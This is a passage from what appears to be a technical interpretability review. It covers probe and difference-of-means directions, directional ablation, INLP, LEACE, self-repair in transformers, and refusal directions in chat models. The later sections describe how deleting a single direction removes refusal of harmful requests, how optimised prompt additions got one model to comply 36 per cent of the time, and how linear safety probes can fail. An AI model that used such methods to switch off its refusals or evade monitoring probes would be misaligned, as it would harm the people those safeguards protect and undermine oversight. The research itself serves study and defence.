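where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within the classes and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction makes full use of the covariances to cancel noise, as a well-fitted probe does. As λ grows, it turns towards the plain difference of means. For two classes, ridge regression moves through the same range of directions.

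When there are fewer examples than dimensions, shrinking λ moves the direction toward the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every difference between two training examples of the same class. All the training examples in a class then have the same value along this direction. The separation looks perfect, but it depends on dimensions in which the sample happened to contain no variation within a class.

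Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for detecting the concept had a λ close to the average variance within the classes. The best directions for steering had a λ 10 to 316 times that value, which put them much closer to the difference of means. When they repeated the comparison at ten layers, λ was larger for steering than for detection in 59 of 60 combinations.

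For truthfulness, when λ equalled the average variance, which is near the best value for detection, the probe's direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. But the difference of means was a much poorer detector. Across both concepts, it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one in 60 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for the best probes.

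A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour. Probes near the detection optimum had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and Sadeghi and Becker could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them before the push disturbed other text too much. The steering effects predicted from these two figures correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects.

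The difference of means has another advantage for interchange patches. By the first-order formula, a patch along the difference between two activations matches the whole-activation patch. A patch along a probe's weights is guaranteed to do so only if the weights point the same way as the model's readout, and fitting a probe doesn't ensure this.

The difference of means is also easier to reproduce. Said and colleagues compared it with the weights of logistic probes trained on the same half-samples. The difference of means agreed better across halves than the probe weights did in all 23 combinations of model, language and method they could test, and in 17 of them the advantage was larger than sampling error would explain.

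The difference of means is not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found directions between the two extremes that steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly. Much of this advantage came from a mismatch between the probes' training texts, which were long extracts from reviews, and the steering prompts, which contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the probes were trained on the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. In Gemma, the difference of means also had a large component that helped with neither detection nor steering. A difference of means includes every property in which the two sets of texts differ, whether or not that property belongs to the feature or affects the output.

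## Does deleting the direction show that the model needs it?

Directional ablation, the usual test for necessity, removes only the value along the direction d, and other directions may carry the feature too. Researchers conclude that the model needed the feature if the behaviour fails after ablation, and that it didn't otherwise. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the whole feature.

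Suppose a feature y is either +1 or −1 and a network stores it twice, so that the activation is (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). A probe that used the first coordinate now returns zero, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. Deleting the component along (1, 1)/√2 leaves (0, 0), from which nothing can recover y.

The effect on the output depends on the readout:

| Output | No ablation | First coordinate deleted | Value along (1, 1)/√2 deleted |
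|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | y | 0 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | y | y | 0 |
| Sum of both | 2y | y | 0 |

If the network reads the second coordinate, deleting the first has no effect, even though the output depends entirely on y. If it reads the sum, the deletion halves the output but keeps its sign, so a yes-or-no answer stays the same. If it reads the first coordinate, the behaviour fails even though y can still be read from the second. That failure shows that the network needs the first copy of y, but it doesn't show what would happen if y were missing altogether.

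### The refit test

The most direct way to check whether an ablation removed a feature is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe predicts the feature as well as the first one did, the ablation did not remove it. Retesting the first probe is not enough, because deleting the direction of its weights makes it fail even if other directions still encode the feature.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how far the two checks can disagree. They gave four language models with seven to nine billion parameters the same maths problems in eleven languages, and trained probes to identify the language. They then deleted a ten-dimensional subspace built from the average activation for each language. At the layers they chose to compare, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the models. A retrained probe stayed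 above 99.7 per cent at every layer. Deleting the directions of greatest variance, found without language labels, also disrupted the original probe in those three models. So a fall in the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the deleted directions have much to do with language.

In 2026, researchers applied the refit test to networks trained on three small tasks. In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations. In the bracket task, it outputs the number of brackets currently open. They trained five kinds of four-layer network: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that carries a running summary along the sequence) and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. The probes read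 the same quantity the network was trained to output.

Refitting the probe after the ablation restored its original accuracy in every combination of task and network. A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, and refitting restored its accuracy even when the researchers deleted all of them.

On the parity and permutation tasks, deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by between 0 and 4.9 per cent. The networks may have read the answer from other directions. This is more plausible than the usual conclusion, that they did not need the feature at that site, because the feature was the answer itself and the site was usually the last layer, where little remains except to turn the activation into an output.

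A patching experiment on Mamba-130M, a pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same tasks, supports this. On parity, replacing the whole activation at the answer's position, with one layer still to run, closed 97.5 per cent of the gap in the right answer's logit between the corrupted and clean runs, so that activation was almost sufficient for the answer. Yet deleting the probe's direction at the last layer removed 0.02 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy, and the deletion was not clearly more damaging at any layer than deleting a random direction.

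Single-direction ablation also doesn't reliably show which layer matters. On the bracket task, Mamba's probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0 per cent. Deleting its direction there removed 0.7 per cent of above-chance accuracy, while the same operation four layers earlier removed 46.3 per cent. The ablation measures how much the model depends on one direction at each layer, which may not match how much it depends on the feature.

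### Deleting one direction after another

If one deletion leaves the feature readable, a researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Delete the directions of its weights from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its directions too.
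4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new classifier must use directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the activations no longer vary along those. The final projection removes the whole subspace formed by the deleted directions at once. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word embeddings, using the words most strongly associated with one gender. A linear classifier at first separated male from female words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent, so this kind of erasure protects only against linear probes.

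Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so researchers also delete a random subspace of equal dimension and compare the damage. The researchers who ran the refit test did this at the first layer where a probe could read the answer well, deleting at most 100 of the activation's 128 dimensions. The table gives averages over four training runs for six of their fifteen combinations. The last two columns show the share of above-chance accuracy the network lost.

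| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe (chance) | Loss | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4% (16.7%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
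| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

On parity and permutations, erasing a subspace removed 78 to 98 per cent of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations, even though these networks had seemed not to need the feature. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9 per cent.

The clearest case is Mamba-2 on parity. Erasure lowered the refitted probe's accuracy almost to chance and nearly destroyed the behaviour, while deleting 66 random directions had no effect. The LSTM's result is harder to interpret because the feature was still present after erasure. Its behaviour failed just as badly, but a refitted probe could still read parity with 86 per cent accuracy. As with the first copy in the two-copy example, the result shows that the network needed the deleted directions.

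On the bracket task, erasure reached the limit of 100 directions in every network, and deleting random subspaces of that size also did a lot of damage. Deleting only 32 directions gives a fairer comparison. The transformer then lost 82.9 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for random directions. The gap was much smaller for the LSTM, which lost 57.1 per cent, against 28.1 per cent for random directions.

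Mamba's results on parity varied widely between training runs, which the average does not show. In one run, the refitted probe scored 51.4 per cent after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. This was the only case where a complete linear erasure had no effect on behaviour. The network may have used a nonlinear trace of the answer, but the experiments do not establish that.

Erasure was less complete in the pretrained models. The researchers deleted up to 256 of 768 dimensions in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer, and the refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The models still lost 89 and 71 per cent of their above-chance accuracy on parity, while deleting random subspaces removed 1 and 2 per cent. The single-direction figures are also less certain, because a separate control in the same experiments gave drops on parity of 19 per cent for the four-layer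 Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, which do not fit the range of 0 to 4.9 per cent. If the larger figures are right, the contrast between deleting one direction and deleting many is smaller.

### Amnesic probing

The idea of removing a feature to see how the model behaves without it is older than these experiments. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned it into a procedure with two controls and applied it to BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the context on both sides.

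"Amnesic Probing" first checks that a linear probe can read a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. It then erases the property with INLP, lets the model continue from the altered activations and measures how often the model still predicts the right word. One control deletes the same number of random directions instead. The other restores the property by attaching a label for its correct value to each altered activation, then retrains the final step and checks whether accuracy recovers. If it does not, the erasure removed more than the property.

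BERT started at about 94 per cent accuracy, which is high because the words were visible in the input. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", lowered accuracy to 61.9 per cent, while the matching random deletion lowered it only to 89.7. Erasing the markers for where a phrase starts did not hurt the model, although a probe could read them with 85 per cent accuracy. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much the erasure hurt the model.

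For some properties, INLP deleted so many dimensions that the result was hard to interpret. To erase dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, but deleting 738 random dimensions lowered it almost as far, to 12.3 per cent. Restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 73.8 per cent, so the erasure had also removed other information.

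Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two methods that delete far fewer directions. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after a random deletion of the same size.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
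|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random deletion, so its result is no evidence that BERT needs them. Mean projection and LEACE had a larger effect than random deletion every time. Their estimates of how much BERT depends on each property also differ greatly from INLP's. Erasing dependency labels seems to cause a drop of 85 percentage points with INLP, but only about 7 with LEACE.

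### Why one direction can be enough

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. Mean projection and LEACE both rely on this result.

A probe's average output for a class is w·μ + b, where w is the probe's weight vector, μ is the class's average activation and b is a constant. If all the classes share the same μ, the probe has the same average output for each of them. With a convex loss, replacing the varying outputs in a class with their average never raises the average loss, so a constant guess is at least as good as the probe. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can improve on the constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference.

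If a feature has two values, the average activations for those values differ along a single direction, the difference of means δ. Deleting that direction makes the averages equal, so no linear probe can predict the feature better than a constant guess. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on LEACE, proves in a blog post that every linear probe that beats a constant guess on a two-valued feature has a positive dot product with δ. Many directions may therefore predict the feature, but they all overlap with δ. Removing a feature with k classes requires deleting at most k − 1 directions. To remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP had deleted 360.

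Deleting a probe's own weight vector usually fails to remove all the class information because the vector isn't parallel to δ. The two-copy activation, with class averages of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), shows this if we add independent normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the first copy and 1 to the second. The best probe relies more on the cleaner copy, with weights proportional to (4, 1), and is right 99 per cent of the time. Deleting that direction leaves the class averages about 1.5 apart along the perpendicular one, where a new probe is right 77 per cent of the time. Deleting the direction of δ, (1, 1)/√2, leaves only noise, and a new probe does no better than chance.

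In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain the same failure for support vector machines, the classifiers INLP normally uses. These choose the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, so their weights depend mainly on the points closest to it. Most of each class can lie elsewhere and remain separable after the deletion. The researchers found that a single mean projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did. They also found that random projections could reproduce the changes INLP's extra rounds made to the embeddings.

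Deleting an estimated difference of means erases the feature only to the extent that the estimate matches the true difference. In the previous section's example with 50 examples per class, the estimated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the true difference. Deleting it leaves 85 per cent of the distance between the true class averages. A new probe trained on enough data could then be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for a probe that used the deleted direction.

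The same deletion would look perfect on the examples used to estimate the direction, because it makes their averages exactly equal. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied language models' errors on medical questions and found that deleting three directions out of 4,096 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 per cent on the examples that supplied the directions. Accuracy hardly changed when the directions came from one half of the data and the classifier was tested on the other. The refit test therefore needs separate data for choosing the directions, training the new probe and testing it.

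A change of dataset may also explain why information about language survived in Punglia and colleagues' experiment. The averages for eleven languages differ in at most ten dimensions, so deleting a ten-dimensional subspace could in principle have erased the differences. But they estimated the subspace on one collection of maths problems and tested it on another, where the averages may differ in other directions.

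A linear rule can still classify most examples correctly when the class averages are equal. Suppose that after an erasure, nine out of ten activations in class A have the value 1 along some direction and the tenth has the value −9, while all of class B has the value 0. Both averages are 0, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of the examples correctly if the classes are equally common. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn about outliers for this reason, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes correctly when their averages are equal.

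### What else an erasure removes

The equal-averages condition determines which differences an erasure must remove, but allows more than one way to remove them. Mean projection measures an activation's component along δ and subtracts that component. For a two-valued feature, LEACE also subtracts along δ, but uses the weights of the best least-squares probe to calculate how much. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, it measures the feature with the filter and removes it with the pattern. Of all the linear methods that make the class averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least in average squared distance. In the noisy two-copy example, this average is 2.4 for LEACE and 2.6 for mean projection.

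The choice of method matters more in a large model. Later layers can compensate when a feature is erased at only one layer, so *LEACE* also describes *concept scrubbing*, which erases the feature at every layer from first to last. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method that also makes the averages equal, but ignores correlations between dimensions, raised the error to 3.24 bits. A researcher using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

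Even the smallest erasure can damage information that is not part of the feature. Suppose an activation is (y, z), where y and z are each +1 or −1 and agree on 90 per cent of inputs, and the network's output is z. The class averages for y are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). Because z has a different average in each class, any linear erasure of y must also remove the part of z that predicts y. LEACE turns (1, 1) into (0, 0.2), and mean projection turns it into (−0.10, 0.12). When y and z agree, the output therefore shrinks by at least 80 per cent, although the network never used y.

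Deleting random directions does not reveal this problem, because they have no particular relation to z. Returning the label, the second control in amnesic probing, doesn't reveal it either. After LEACE, the second coordinate is z − 0.8y, so a retrained network given the label y can add 0.8y and recover z exactly. Performance then returns in full, which would normally count as evidence that removing y caused the drop. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use the returned label to make up for damage to other properties.

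Deleting a direction found by a probe can also damage other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that a probe gives some weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour the intended one. Repeatedly deleting the directions such probes find can fail to remove the intended feature and, in the worst case, destroy everything the model needs for its task.

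The damage is often small in practice. When *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The damage depends on how strongly the erased feature correlates with whatever the model uses. A researcher can partly check this by probing for likely candidates before and after the erasure. If performance falls after a thorough erasure, the safest conclusion is that the model needs the feature or something linearly correlated with it.

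### Detecting, steering and silencing

These distinctions matter in practice because developers increasingly use probe directions to monitor and control language models. An April 2026 blog post, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, separates three uses of a direction: *detecting* a behaviour by classifying activations, *steering* the model away from the behaviour by subtracting the direction, and *silencing* the behaviour by deleting the direction at every token. The post treats steering as a test of sufficiency and silencing as a test of necessity.

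It compares differences of means with the weights of logistic probes for two behaviours, refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four families of models. It reports that every direction could steer, with stronger pushes producing larger effects, and that detection on new data was almost always accurate. One exception is the difference of means in Mistral, which detected refusal no better than chance. Silencing worked much less consistently:

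| Model and behaviour | Deleting the difference of means | Deleting the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour falls | Behaviour falls |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rises by 3 points | Behaviour falls |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour falls | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Behaviour does not fall | No fall at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The post attributes the failures of the difference of means to confounds, such as refused and accepted requests differing in formality or length. To correct for these, it removes the direction of greatest variation within the classes before computing the difference. In Gemma-2, deleting this corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 percentage points.

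The post then proposes using the plain difference of means if the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. If deleting the chosen direction has no clear effect, the conclusion under this rule is that no linear direction at that layer silences the behaviour. The rule produced an effective direction in 17 of 22 cases and flagged the other five. However, the author chose the threshold on the same data and is least confident about how well it would transfer to other behaviours.

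The test does not fully support the alarm. Silencing deletes one direction, and the post does not report refitting a probe afterwards. Where the behaviour survived, the activations may still have contained the feature along other directions. The test can show at most that the model did not need the deleted direction. Deleting a larger subspace might still have silenced the behaviour, as it did in the parity and permutation networks.

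Silencing is also a poor test of necessity because it measures only how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a model refuses a request when the value along d is above −4, and harmful requests average −3 while harmless ones average −5. Deleting the direction sets both to 0, so the model refuses everything. The refusal rate rises even though the model had relied entirely on d to tell the two kinds of request apart. The 3-point rise in Gemma-2 is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the difference of means. A better test would check whether the model still refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, and refit a probe to see whether the activations still distinguish them.

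Deletion is more informative when it succeeds. If deleting a direction suppresses the behaviour and deleting random directions does not, the behaviour depends on something along that direction, though this may be a property correlated with the labelled feature rather than the feature itself.

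## How can a feature spread over several subspaces escape a one-direction test?

A network may hold the same feature in more than one place, as in the two-copy example of the previous section. We call each place a *carrier* and give it the value 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A one-direction test usually changes only one carrier, so its result depends on how later computation combines the carriers.

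Suppose there are two carriers. The adding test starts from an input without the feature, where both carriers are 0, and sets one to 1. The deleting test starts from an input with the feature, where both are 1, and sets one to 0. The table gives the output, which is 1 when the behaviour occurs in full.

| How later computation combines the carriers | Add one | Add both | Delete one | Delete both |
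|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (maximum) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed (minimum) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows match the small OR and AND networks described earlier. The output depends on the feature in every row, but testing the carriers one at a time can mislead a researcher. If the network takes the maximum, the researcher would conclude that it needs neither carrier. If it takes the minimum, they would conclude that neither carrier can produce the behaviour.

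With the average, each test shows half the effect, so whether the answer changes depends on the cutoff. If the model answers "yes" whenever the output is above 0.4, adding one carrier produces a "yes" and deleting one doesn't remove it, as with the maximum. If the cutoff is 0.6, adding one carrier doesn't produce a "yes", but deleting one removes it, as with the minimum.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that noising can miss inputs to an OR gate and denoising can miss inputs to an AND gate, while either test finds every input to an ADDER gate. Running both tests therefore distinguishes the gates, provided the tests are equally sensitive. If one test has a stricter cutoff, it can miss the half-sized effects of an ADDER gate, so that the gate looks like one of the other two. In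 language models, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that a task requires.

The problem grows with the number of subspaces that carry the feature. If any one of ten is enough, deleting nine changes nothing, and a researcher who didn't know which ones to delete would have 1,023 combinations to try.

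### When two carriers are really one direction

A feature can affect many coordinates and still lie along a single direction. Suppose the two carriers are coordinates of one activation and always have the same value, so the activation is either (0, 0) or (1, 1) and varies only along (1, 1)/√2. Describing the feature as two carriers is then a choice of axes. An interchange patch along the combined direction changes both carriers, so it gives the results in the "both" columns of the table, however later computation combines them. The difference of means also points along this direction.

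A feature can escape a one-direction test when the subspaces that carry it vary separately. Suppose half of the inputs with the feature give the activation (1, 0), the other half give (0, 1), and inputs without it give (0, 0). The difference of means points along (1, 1)/√2, but deleting that direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). If the output is the larger coordinate, it falls only from 1 to 0.5. Deleting the first coordinate's direction reduces the output to 0 for the first group of inputs and has no effect on the second. Deleting one direction never reduces it to 0 for both groups. A researcher whose test inputs all came from the first group would miss the second subspace.

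If the output were the sum of the coordinates, deleting (1, 1)/√2 would work for both groups, because the remaining coordinates would sum to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. More generally, when a single linear readout takes the feature from one site, deleting the direction of the readout's weights always removes the feature's effect. A feature carried by several separately varying subspaces at one site can therefore survive every one-direction deletion only if later computation combines them nonlinearly or has more than one readout.

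Carriers can also be at different layers or token positions. A patch at one site leaves a carrier at another site untouched, even if both lie along the same direction. Deleting that direction at every site would remove both, but would still miss a carrier along a different direction.

Different subspaces may also serve different readouts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it. A model could stop refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful, which an experiment that scored only refusals would have missed.

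### Compensation by later components

Deleting a feature's only active carrier may also have little effect, because later components compensate for the deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with seven billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, then compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell.

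At middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Some later attention layers contributed more to the answer than before, and some later MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't have taught it to compensate.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded what the removed head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation came from the final normalisation step, which divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to make the activation smaller,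 so the division amplifies what all the other components contributed. A deletion can therefore have a weak effect even if no other component carries the feature.

Backup components can hide almost all of a deletion's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-2 Small chooses between names such as Mary and John, removing all three name-mover heads lowers the right name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

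Gong and colleagues prove that a backup which does nothing in the intact model can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and the same effect when removed alone. Their method measures how much each component's effect grows after the main heads are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the method was detecting backups for particular heads rather than a general response to damage.

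Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the backup response is already present in the intact model, whereas these results suggest that backups switch on when something breaks. In each of the four models they studied, which had seven to nine billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of true-or-false judgements. A neuron adds a varying multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so changing its activation is close to patching one direction.

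Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. A component that switches on should show a sudden change at some point. For 68 of the directions, the contribution instead followed a roughly straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 at the opposite statement's value. γ was negative for 52 of the 68, so those 52 supported the original judgement more as its signal weakened.

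A backup component can respond in a straight line and still seem inactive in the intact model. If a = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, its contribution is 0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 1 at the far end. The component appears to switch on, but the way it responds to the signal never changes. The evidence for straight lines comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

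Experiments by Ahmad and colleagues also show why it matters to change carriers together. In the models with two main neurons, changing both moved the later directions more than changing either alone. At small doses, the joint effect was larger than the two separate effects added together. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal the untouched neuron still carries when only one is changed.

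The amount of compensation can also depend on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that help a model retrieve the right name and measured where the compensation came from. After they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Some components supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more, heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less, and the final normalisation supplied the rest.

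They then compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the compensation was about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead ended slightly larger than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead ended about 0.38 logits smaller. Deleting the heads would therefore have made the same contribution look useless in the smallest model and important in the largest.

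Most of these experiments removed heads or whole layers, so their percentages do not apply directly to single directions. But they show that the unpatched model can use a direction that fails the deleting test. Holding later components at their unpatched values removes the compensation. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups they had found at their original outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply.

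### One direction that controls refusal

In language models, these ideas have been tested most thoroughly on refusal of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction that passed both tests by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Deleting this direction reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

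Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that performed best in both tests on separate validation data. This shows that a suitable direction exists, but the search was not designed to test whether others would work too. They added the direction at one layer but deleted it at every layer and position. The deletion therefore affects every site that carries refusal along that direction, and does not show that refusal depends on a single site.

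Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did find others by using gradient descent to search for regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a *cone*, which contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

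A cone of this kind can exist even when a model has only one refusal feature and one readout. Suppose harmful requests give the activation (1, 1), harmless ones give (0, 0), and the model refuses when the sum of the coordinates exceeds 1.2. The difference of means has length √2, so suppose the adding test shifts a harmless request's activation by that distance.

| Direction | Sum after deleting it from (1, 1) | Sum after adding it to (0, 0) | Passes both tests? |
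|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | Yes |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | 0 | No |

Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also passes, so the passing directions form a two-dimensional cone. But the two coordinates always move together, and the feature lies along the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The other directions pass because each overlaps with this one enough to move the sum past the cutoff.

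The claims "one direction suffices" and "several directions exist" are therefore compatible, because the first means that at least one direction passes both tests and the second means that more than one does. They would conflict only if the first also meant that no other direction affects refusal, which neither test can show.

### Are the refusal directions independent?

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference of means and found that deleting either one weakened the other in later layers.

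They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions d₁ and d₂ are *representationally independent* if deleting either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. Comparing across all these layers includes indirect effects that pass through nonlinear computation.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions one at a time, with a penalty for violating this condition. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference of means and of all earlier directions. Several suppressed refusal clearly better than random directions did, although later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together suppressed refusal more often, and deleting four or more had a larger effect than deleting the difference of means. Deleting several differences of means from different layers brought no such improvement.

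They interpret this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. The directions seem to contribute separately to the result, but one mechanism could produce the same pattern. If the activation in the example above had a third coordinate that was always 10, deleting the first coordinate would barely change the activation's cosine similarity with the second, from 0.0990 to 0.0995. If later layers passed the first two coordinates on unchanged, the two would be almost exactly independent by the definition, and deleting both would lower the sum further than deleting one, even though a single readout adds them up. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised all their directions for the same target responses and so may have missed more distinct mechanisms.

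Directions that pass both tests suggest that refusal occurs when the sum of its carriers reaches a cutoff, at least on the prompts tested and at the doses used. If each direction were a complete backup for the others, deleting one would leave refusal intact, as in the "either" row of the first table. If refusal required every carrier, adding just one would not produce it.

Inputs can also change the activation along at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised additions to harmful prompts so that they lowered the activation's similarity to the first independent direction, and the model then complied 36 per cent of the time. Their experiment doesn't show that the activation varies much along that direction on ordinary requests.

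### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, for example when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. They used only 32 prompts per class, so sampling error probably lowered these similarities. But sampling error would not explain why the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

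In the adding test, the 11 directions looked nearly interchangeable. At the dose used for Gemma, pushing along any of them made the model refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100 per cent of the benign ones. Refusal rates this close to 100 per cent can hide differences in the directions' strength. The wording of the refusals differed, however. Some directions made the model stress that it was not human, while others made it express confusion or cite safety.

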